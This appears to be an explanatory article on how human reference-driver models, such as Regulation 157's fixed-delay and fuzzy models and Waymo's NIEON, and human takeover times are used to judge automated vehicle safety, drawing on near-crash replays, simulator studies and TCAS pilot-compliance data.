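In a slow cut-in, the model brakes just after the other car touches the line, but in a fast one, more than half of the other car is already in the lane by the time the model brakes. A person can see that a car is coming across quickly and respond sooner, as accumulation models of road users would predict, but the fixed-delay model has the same delay whatever the car's sideways speed.

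### The fuzzy safety model

"Performance model 2", also called the fuzzy safety model, represents a driver who anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to it. Fuzzy logic replaces a yes-or-no judgement, such as "the gap is unsafe", with a degree between 0 and 1.

The model first checks whether the other car, at its present sideways speed, would reach the automated car's path before the automated car had passed it:

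sideways gap / sideways speed < (gap ahead + lengths of both cars) / closing speed + 0.1 seconds

If so, it calculates two scores. The proactive score, P, rises from 0 to 1 as the gap shrinks below the distance that would allow comfortable braking even if the other car braked hard. The critical score, C, rises above 0 only when a collision is close. After a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, the model brakes at a rate, in metres per second squared, of

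4 × P when C is 0, and 4 + 2 × C when C is above 0

The formulas can make the model brake for very mild threats. Suppose the automated car is travelling at 90 km/h and a car in the next lane, 58 metres ahead, is doing 72 km/h. The gap would take almost 12 seconds to close. With the regulation's settings, P is about 0.5 and C is 0, so the model brakes at about 2 metres per second squared if the sideways check finds a risk. If each car is 4.5 metres long and their sides are 1.7 metres apart, a sideways drift of 13 centimetres per second is enough for the check to find one. A car could easily drift that fast without leaving its lane.

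### Replaying 38 near-crashes

In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) found only one earlier test of these models, and it used recordings of everyday motorway driving. They therefore tested both models on real emergencies.

Olleja and colleagues took their data from SHRP2, a study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving in six regions of the United States over two years. A search for dangerous cut-ins produced 685 events, of which only three were crashes. An earlier project had reviewed 209 of these and kept 51. It left out events that happened at very low speeds or on curved roads, events with poor data, and events where the driver steered instead of braking, was distracted, or was never in much danger. Olleja and colleagues dropped another 13 that they couldn't reconstruct well enough, which left 38 near-crashes.

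The researchers used counterfactual simulation, which replays a recorded event with a model's reaction in place of the driver's. They marked the other car's position in the video and rebuilt the event on a computer. They held the driver's car at a constant speed from the moment the driver had begun to brake until the model reacted. The other car followed its recorded path whatever the model did. With no reaction at all, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

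The fixed-delay model reacted in 34 events and braked later than the human driver in 27 of them. It crashed in three events, all with the other car moving sideways relatively fast, which is where the formula predicts trouble. None of the four events without a reaction ended in a crash. In three of them, the time to collision was above 2 seconds when the model's delay ended and then kept rising. In the fourth, the model detected the cut-in only after it had started to overtake.

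The fuzzy model braked earlier than the driver in 28 of the 38 events and never crashed. In five events it braked more than 2 seconds earlier, and in one it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

| | Human drivers | Fixed-delay model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median start of braking, compared with the driver | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Other car still fully in its own lane when braking started | 63% | 35% | 71% |
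| Median position of the other car's nearer side at that moment | 0.23 m before the lane marking | 0.24 m past it | 0.30 m before it |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The crash comparison somewhat favours the human drivers, because a near-crash is by definition an event in which the driver avoided a collision. An equally skilled driver facing the same 38 events might have hit someone. Crashes made up less than 0.5% of the original 685 events, so the advantage is probably small, though many of those events were milder than the ones in the final sample. Three crashes in the 24 events where a crash was possible are also too few for a precise rate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 32%. The evidence that the model brakes late is stronger, because it comes from all 34 events and the difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

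How bad the delay is depends on how good the human drivers were. Two-thirds of them were under 35, compared with about a third of licensed drivers in the United States, so many were probably inexperienced. The recording system found events mainly through hard braking or swerving, which excluded drivers who noticed the danger early and slowed gently. It also excluded drivers who never noticed the danger and avoided a crash by luck, but Olleja and colleagues think that was less common. The sample also left out distracted drivers, which made it safer, and the mildest events, which probably made it riskier.

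Olleja and colleagues conclude that the sample probably resembles average drivers, or slightly worse ones. A competent and careful driver should then have braked earlier than these people did, which makes the fixed-delay model look even worse. For the same reason, the fuzzy model's braking earlier than the sample is partly justified, but it often responds to small sideways movements well before the lane change begins. It showed the same fault in the earlier test on everyday driving, where it often braked for cars that never crossed the lane marking.

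Olleja and colleagues suggest giving both models a measure of urgency, such as the time left before the other car enters the lane. That could make the fixed-delay model respond sooner to fast cut-ins and stop the fuzzy model from braking for slow drifts. They didn't test a corrected version. Their data also covered only cut-ins, so the models haven't been checked against real near-crashes in the regulation's other two situations.

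A much larger test should be possible. The vehicle-regulation catalogue GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists an October 2026 European Commission analysis that used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2 to test warning indicators rather than driver models.

### How a wrong yardstick changes the verdict

A reference driver that reacts too slowly crashes in situations where a person would not. The test then classifies those crashes as unpreventable, so having them doesn't count against an automated car. An over-cautious reference driver avoids crashes that no reasonable person could have avoided, and the automated car fails for having them.

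Suppose another car cuts in and the gap closes at 10 metres per second. From the moment the other car has moved 0.375 metres sideways, the fixed-delay model uses up 11.5 metres during its delay and another 9.5 metres while braking, so it needs a gap of 21 metres to avoid a crash. A person who brakes half a second sooner and equally hard needs 16 metres. An over-cautious model might need only 10 metres, because it had already started slowing down during an earlier, harmless drift.

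| Gap in the test | Person | Reference driver | Automated car | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 m | Avoids the crash (needs 16 m) | Slow model crashes (needs 21 m) | Crashes (needs 19 m) | The car passes, although it is worse than the person |
| 12 m | Crashes (needs 16 m) | Over-cautious model avoids the crash (needs 10 m) | Crashes (needs 14 m) | The car fails, although it is better than the person |

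The error changes the test result only for cars whose ability lies between the person's and the model's. Whichever of these yardsticks is used, a car that needs 25 metres fails and one that needs 8 metres passes. A model that is too slow is therefore most dangerous when cars are slightly worse than people, which is when regulators most need the test to work.

A yardstick that is over-cautious by accident may be strict about the wrong things, even though a regulator could reasonably choose to hold machines to a higher standard than people. A manufacturer could satisfy the fuzzy model by building a car that brakes whenever a neighbouring car drifts slightly. Olleja and colleagues warn that such a car could annoy its passengers and be a hazard to surrounding traffic, because other drivers wouldn't expect it to brake.

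The regulation also has no rule for cases in which its two models give different results. With a fast cut-in, the fuzzy model may avoid a crash that the fixed-delay model can't, so the same crash could count as preventable or unpreventable depending on which model is used.

### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, developed its own reference driver, NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". NIEON represents a driver who is sober, alert and looking at the danger. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how the company used it before starting driverless service in Phoenix and San Francisco.

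The tests cover situations in which another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light, and the Waymo car has to respond. Waymo takes these situations from human drivers' crashes and near-crashes, its own driving data, and experts' knowledge of where the cars will operate. Most tests run in simulation, many of them with sensor data recorded on a test track. Waymo also runs tests on the track to check the simulated results.

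NIEON's response time depends on how quickly the conflict develops:

response time = a + b × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time runs from the first sign of a conflict to the point when the danger is clear. The model's response time, measured from the first sign, is a plus b times the ramp-up time. Waymo fitted this relationship to recordings of human drivers. If a is 0.4 seconds and b is 0.8, a ramp-up time of half a second gives a response time of 0.8 seconds. A ramp-up time of 2 seconds gives a response time of 2 seconds. In both cases, the fixed-delay model in Regulation 157 would respond 1.15 seconds after its position threshold was crossed.

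Waymo sets the strictness of the test by shifting a, the intercept. Lowering it from 0.4 to 0.2 seconds makes the reference driver respond 0.2 seconds sooner in every conflict, a difference of 3 metres at a closing speed of 15 metres per second. This keeps the link between urgency and response time and lets Waymo require better than typical human performance. But data on human drivers can't determine how much better, so Waymo chooses part of the standard that its own cars must meet. Publishing the results for several values of a would show how much the result depends on that choice.

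In some ways, the standard is demanding. NIEON represents a driver who never looks away from the road, although all real drivers sometimes do. The test also simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever turns out best, whereas a real driver would have to choose without knowing the result. In reconstructions of fatal collisions, NIEON prevented 84% of the serious injury risk when it replaced the driver responding to someone else's mistake. Kusano and colleagues present this figure as support for NIEON as a benchmark of high-quality driving, but it doesn't show how closely the model matches a real attentive driver, because nobody knows what such a driver would have done in the same collisions.

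Waymo requires the car to do at least as well as NIEON overall in each group of similar situations, which is more lenient than requiring it in every situation. The company groups situations by the type of conflict and the other road user involved. This keeps good results with cars from hiding bad results with pedestrians, but a car can still do worse than NIEON in one situation if it does better in others from the same group. Waymo also doesn't weight the situations by how often they occur, so the results can't predict a crash rate.

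Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the method rely on expert judgement and simplifying assumptions. Olleja and colleagues recommend considering NIEON's approach for future benchmarks, but they did not run it on their 38 near-crashes. That test would show whether a response time that depends on urgency corrects the fixed-delay model's late braking without making the modelled driver over-cautious.

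### Grading against many drivers

Testers can also use the range of behaviour in a large group of drivers instead of a single simulated driver. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, University of Michigan, 2026) compares the gentlest braking that would avoid a collision in each simulated cut-in with how hard people braked in recorded cut-ins. A test is medium-risk if only 1% to 10% of the recorded drivers braked as hard as it requires, high-risk if fewer than 1% did, and infeasible, and therefore excluded, if none did.

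This method needs no assumption about reaction time, but it can underestimate what drivers can do, which is the opposite of the fuzzy model's error. People rarely brake as hard as they can, so the hardest braking in ordinary recordings may be well below what a competent driver could manage in an emergency. Some crashes that a person could avoid would then count as unavoidable.

Liu and colleagues also graded how cautiously the car drove. They tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in 36 cut-ins with three runs each. It passed without a collision but overreacted in 81% of cases, which a test that counted only crashes would have missed. The system did much worse overall, passing tests of only 6 of 14 driving skills.

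### Telling a driver model from a human driver

Safety tests also use simulated drivers to control the traffic around the automated car. These drivers should behave like ordinary people, including careless ones, whereas a reference driver should be competent and careful. Unrealistic traffic can distort the test results. For example, if the simulated drivers always make room, the car is never tested with drivers who don't.

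Tang, Zillmann and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Driving Turing Test With Think-Aloud Protocol*, tested whether people could tell a driver model from a human driver. Thirty people in a driving simulator met a pink car in three motorway situations: it joined from a slip road, overtook a truck, or had to swap lanes with them before a fork. A person in another simulator controlled the pink car in half of the drives, and a model called i4Driving controlled it in the other half. The researchers told participants that a computer always controlled the car and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how realistic its driving was compared with a human driver's.

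Tang and colleagues took ratings of 1 to 3 to mean that the participant thought a model was driving the car, took 5 to 7 to mean a human was, and left out ratings of 4. Participants were right 67.3% of the time, whereas random guessing would be right about half the time. They also rated the model as clearly less realistic and less predictable than the human driver. Tang and colleagues nonetheless conclude that people couldn't reliably tell the two apart.

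The results probably differed greatly between the two kinds of drive, which the overall figure doesn't show. The paper's breakdown lists 108 judgements of the human driver, but only 90 drives had one, so the rows and columns appear to be swapped. If so, participants judged the human driver to be human 86% of the time and the model to be human 52% of the time.

Participants' comments, spoken aloud while driving, help to explain the ratings. Fifteen people mentioned that the pink car failed to merge and drove onto the hard shoulder or vanished. This happened when they sped up to block it, because the model searches for a gap behind the car ahead without accounting for cars coming from behind. Sixteen people said that it cut them off sharply. Eight noticed that it did not respond to their indicator, which the simulator never passed on to the model. The most common complaint was about strong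 acceleration and speeding, which occurred because the experiment required the pink car to catch up with the truck in time.

The comments are more useful to a developer than the 67.3%, because they show what to fix. A better score wouldn't make the model suitable as a reference driver, because people can drive in a recognisably human way while looking at their phones, and the experiment involved ordinary merging and overtaking, not emergencies.

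### The UN rules in late 2026

In June 2026, UNECE's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, UN Regulation 185 and a parallel global technical regulation. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they were expected to take effect in about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027. The dates may refer to different documents.

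The new rules keep the competent and careful driver as the minimum standard, but they cover far more than motorway lane keeping, and a braking model for three situations couldn't represent all of city driving. They rely on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The draft approved in January set no single performance threshold, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must also monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road, which could reveal that a car passed only because the yardstick was too lenient.

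A guidance document will explain how to apply the human standard. The July 2026 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the competent and careful driver as a general, technology-neutral concept. Manufacturers would explain how they define and apply it, and could use a reference driver, an approach based on the vehicle's behaviour, or both. No approach is presumed better than another. The proposal also includes a call for care in selecting and interpreting data on human drivers, which matters because the choice of drivers and events affected how Olleja and colleagues could interpret their results.

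The guidance was still a draft in autumn 2026. A UNECE working party forwarded it for discussion in November, with possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A group responsible for the next phase of the rules is due to meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to propose changes.

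This flexibility lets manufacturers replace a poor model without waiting for the law to change, but it also means two companies could meet the same standard with reference drivers that react at different speeds. An approval authority would then need to check each reference driver against real emergencies, including how early it brakes and what it brakes for, before relying on a finding that the car is at least as good.

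## Safety tests that count on a person stepping in

Many safety arguments rely on a real person as well as a reference driver. They assume the person will respond correctly and in time when a machine hands back control or gives a warning. If that prediction is wrong, a machine that worked as intended can still be involved in a crash.

### The handover rules in Regulation 157

Besides its two driver models, Regulation 157 sets rules for returning control to the driver, who may look away from the road while the system is active. When the system reaches something it can't handle, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it issues a takeover request. Under the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the handover works as follows:

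1. If the car knows about the event in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must make the request early enough to stop before the event without the driver's help. If the event is unexpected, it must make the request as soon as it detects the problem.
2. The car keeps driving while it waits, and the warning becomes stronger within 4 seconds.
3. If the driver doesn't respond, the car brings itself to a controlled stop, starting no sooner than 10 seconds after the request began.
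4. After a severe failure, the car may start to stop immediately.

At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, normally the limit for this kind of stop, takes another 163 metres. A request for the driver to take over therefore has to come more than 500 metres before a planned event.

The car stops itself if the driver doesn't take over within 10 seconds, so the rule doesn't assume that everyone can. The driver matters more after a severe failure, when the car may no longer be able to meet the regulation's requirements. The driver also matters when they take over quickly without understanding the traffic, because taking control cancels the automatic stop.

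The car must monitor whether the driver is available, using at least two signs from the previous 30 seconds. Blinking and deliberate head movements both count, although people also blink while absorbed in a phone. When the driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a request, the car checks for stronger evidence of attention, such as whether the driver is looking mainly at the road or the mirrors.

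### How long drivers take

Takeover time is measured from the request to take over, or from a critical event if there is no request, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. The studies' 520 average takeover times, one for each group of participants and set of conditions, had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

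Individual drivers must vary even more, because each of the 520 figures is an average for a group. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) mistakenly describes them as 520 takeovers, which makes the range look like the full spread between people.

Many of the studies compared two conditions directly, which helps to identify causes:

| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
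|---|---|
| More time available before the limit | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 s slower |
| Doing a visual task with free hands | 0.29 s slower |
| Receiving a request instead of none | 0.58 s faster |
| Receiving a sound instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 s faster |

The last figure comes from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect, even though several studies compared people in their twenties with people around 70.

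The average takeover time is hard to interpret because it depends on how much time drivers have. Drivers with time to spare often check the mirrors or adjust their seat first, so a slow takeover doesn't mean they couldn't have responded faster. Some studies also found that drivers with little time braked or steered dangerously hard, so a fast takeover isn't necessarily good. Developers therefore can't assume from emergency tests that people will need the same time, or behave the same way, in a routine handover.

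### Why the slow tail matters more than the mean

A driver who responds in 3 seconds doesn't make up for one who needs 15. The risk depends on how many people respond too slowly, and that number can differ greatly between two groups with the same average response time.

In an experiment reported in *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, 26 people used a simulated car that asked them to take over in ordinary motorway traffic. The median takeover time was 4.46 seconds when they had nothing else to do and 6.06 seconds when they were reading a magazine. The times roughly followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. For such a distribution,

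share slower than t = 1 − Φ(ln(t / m) / σ)

Here m is the median, σ measures the spread of the logarithms of the times, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the spread of 2.39 seconds reported for the readers is a standard deviation, σ is about 0.36. The table compares this distribution with an invented one that has the same mean but a larger spread:

| Distribution | Median | Mean | Slower than 10 s | Slower than 15 s |
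|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on the readers | 6.1 s | 6.5 s | 8% | 0.6% |
| Invented, with σ = 0.57 | 5.5 s | 6.5 s | 15% | 4% |

The second group has a faster median, but almost seven times as many people in it need more than 15 seconds. A test that compared only the averages would rate the two groups as equal.

Even the log-normal curve may underestimate the slowest responses. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites a range of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds from what appears to be the same experiment. Under the curve for drivers who were reading, a response as slow as 25.7 seconds would occur less than once in 30,000 takeovers, but the experiment had only about 600. The slow responses weren't failures, because drivers had been told to take over only when it felt safe. But they show that a curve can fit most drivers and still be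 badly wrong about the slowest few, who matter most.

The conditions can also affect drivers who respond quickly differently from those who respond slowly. Dinparastdjadid (2020) analysed simulator data in *Modeling Drivers’ Takeover from Conditional Automation* and found that changes in the time available, the visual task and the type of event shifted some parts of the distribution of takeover times more than others. A better warning might therefore speed up drivers who were already quick and do little for the slow ones. Dinparastdjadid also modelled takeovers as a process of accumulating evidence until it reaches a threshold that falls over time. This model predicts the distribution of takeover times, not only the average.

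In *Measuring the Transition Window in Conditional Automation*, Gaspar, Schwarz and colleagues looked for the shortest warning that still let drivers take over in time. Forty people sorted emails on a phone while a simulated car drove through traffic jams. Each time a stopped vehicle or roadworks appeared ahead, they had to take over and steer around the obstacle. The warning period started at 7.5 seconds, then got shorter after each success and longer after each failure. A success meant starting to brake or steer at least 4.6 seconds before the car would have hit the obstacle, a standard based on drivers who had been watching the road.

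Most drivers finished with a warning period of 4 to 5 seconds, but the 85th percentile was about 6.5 seconds. The design only allowed final periods between about 4.4 and 7.5 seconds, so it couldn't show how much time the slowest drivers would have needed. Drivers who were looking at the road when the hazard appeared usually succeeded even with short warnings. Those looking down at the phone succeeded only about half the time, but their success rate rose to 82% with warnings of 7 to 7.5 seconds.

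A fixed warning period suits some drivers much better than others. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* proposes adjusting the period to the driver and the traffic. But the car would then have to predict how long each driver will take to regain control, and a prediction that was too short would leave the slowest drivers with too little time.

### In control but not yet aware

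A driver can switch off the automation before understanding what is happening on the road. Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, measured several stages of the process with 60 people in a simulator. Some were reading on a tablet or playing Tetris when the request came. After a highly distracting drive, it took the following times for 90% of drivers to reach each stage:

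| Stage | Time after the request |
|---|---|
| First look at the road | 3–4 s |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 s |
| Automation switched off | 7–8 s |
| First looks at the mirror and speedometer | 12–15 s |

Most of these drivers had taken over, by the usual definition, within the regulation's 10 seconds, but some had not yet checked the traffic behind them or their own speed. A glance at a mirror is only a rough sign of awareness, since a person can look without taking much in. Even so, a safety case that treats every driver who presses a button in time as a success may include some who are not ready to change lanes. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans with Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* argues that meaningful human control depends on how much time people have for an informed judgement, as well as on who makes the decision.

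Recordings from real driving also show that danger can grow after a takeover. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using systems that steer and control speed but require the driver to keep watching the road. They examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off.

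Part of this is expected, because the gap was already closing and brakes take time to work. But it means that a test should keep measuring after the driver takes over. Takeover time is also hard to define in these recordings. In 65.6% of takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the automation switched off. Many of these drivers were reacting to the road instead of to a request, so there was no obvious moment to start timing.

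### What pilots do when the alarm sounds

Aviation has a similar problem with the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). When two aircraft risk colliding, TCAS gives the pilots an instruction, called a resolution advisory (RA), on how to change their rate of climb or descent. The airline association IATA and the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL call the pilots' response the most important single factor in how well TCAS performs, in guidance described in SKYbrary's *Assessment of Pilot Responses to RA* (2023).

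The collision-avoidance calculations assume a standard pilot, who waits for a fixed delay and then changes the aircraft's vertical speed at a fixed rate. The *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool*, which checks recorded flights against this standard, gives that rate as a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity (0.25 g). If an aircraft is flying level and the advisory calls for a climb of 1,500 feet per minute, the standard pilot reaches that climb rate about 3 seconds after the delay ends. Each extra second of delay leaves the aircraft another 25 feet below the calculated height. If the pilot instead descends at 1,500 feet per minute, the aircraft falls another 50 feet below the calculated height every second.

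EUROCONTROL's *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022) uses radar recordings to check this assumption against real alerts. The usual method compares the aircraft's vertical speed at a given time after the alert with the speed the standard pilot would have reached by then, allowing an error of 300 feet per minute for imprecise data. One radar assessment classified only 38% of advisories as followed, and 58% as either not followed or flown in the opposite direction. Twelve seconds after the alert, compliance was markedly better, but pilots were still not flying almost a third of the advisories correctly, and the share of excessive reactions had doubled.

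Delay therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of the gap between the standard pilot and real ones. Radar can make a correct response look late, because the altitude readings are coarse and the tracking lags behind the aircraft. It also can't show why a pilot ignored an instruction; the pilot may already have had the other aircraft in sight. These limitations make the exact percentages uncertain, but a model in which every pilot responds promptly and correctly is clearly too optimistic.

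One remedy is to change the machine so that people are less likely to misunderstand it. For example, version 7.1 of TCAS addressed confusion about a type of advisory to which pilots sometimes responded by flying in the wrong direction (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2018).

Another approach is to use a more realistic model of the pilot in the safety calculations. Some later models varied the pilot's delay at random, and others gave pilots a fixed probability of responding, estimated from pooled records. Both types of model treated every encounter alike, although pilots' responses depend on the aircraft's altitude, its vertical speed and the advisory itself. Researchers then used radar data from tens of thousands of encounters in US airspace to estimate a separate probability of compliance for each kind of encounter.

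A model that assumes average compliance will underestimate collisions if pilots comply least in the most dangerous encounters. Suppose, for illustration, that pilots follow 90% of advisories in easy encounters and 30% in difficult ones, and that following an advisory always prevents a collision. If nobody responded, 1 in 1,000 easy encounters and 9 in 1,000 difficult ones would end in a collision. For 1,000 encounters of each kind, a model that uses the average compliance of 60% would predict 4 collisions in total, but the expected number is 6.4.

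The encounter-specific model predicts whether pilots comply, but not how quickly or strongly they respond. It therefore corrects only one part of the standard response, and a simulation still needs a model of the delay and the manoeuvre.

### When people expect the emergency

In experiments, people usually know that something is about to happen. Gaspar and colleagues' participants practised with the system and then faced 12 hazards in about 35 minutes. In the experiment with magazine readers, the car signalled for a change of control every 30 to 45 seconds. A driver on a real road may go months without an urgent signal to take over.

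People take over faster when they expect to have to. Zhang and colleagues found that people took control about 1 second faster the second time than the first, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request, though few studies tested the effect of anticipation. Of the 129 studies, 92 tested the same people under more than one condition, so many published averages include responses from people who had already practised.

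An average response time can hide a slow response to the first, unexpected hazard. If a person faces 12 hazards and takes 1 second longer on the first, their average rises by only 0.08 seconds. The first response is probably the best guide to how a person will respond in a rare emergency, so researchers should report it separately.

Average response times also leave out people who never respond. Zhang and colleagues note that this sometimes happened and that the published means exclude those cases. *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* describes a 1997 experiment in which adaptive cruise control, which regulates a car's speed and following distance, malfunctioned and more than a third of drivers failed to regain control. The average response time of the remaining drivers would not have shown this failure rate.

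Simulators can also make people look worse than they would on the road, because participants may feel little danger and so take longer to act. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026), in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, cite an on-road study in which people took over faster than in a simulator. Zhang and colleagues think simulators may correctly show which conditions speed people up or slow them down, even if the exact times are wrong. Simulators are therefore better suited to comparing two warning designs than to setting how many seconds people need to take over safely.

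People in a short trial on a real road may also expect to have to step in. Bazilinskyy and colleagues put eight professional driving assessors in the back of a car with dummy controls, while a hidden driver imitated an automated system in motorway traffic. The assessors were told they could take their eyes off the road, but they generally kept watching the traffic and preparing to step in. They were also describing their thoughts aloud, and the session was brief. Someone who uses the system every day may look away much more, and Gaspar and colleagues' results suggest that this would make a successful takeover far less likely.

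Measuring rare failures also requires very many participants, because a researcher can surprise each person with a first emergency only once. If all 40 people in an experiment respond correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would require about 3,000 people to face an unexpected emergency without a single failure. Recordings of real alerts can eventually provide that many cases, but only after people have begun to rely on the system.
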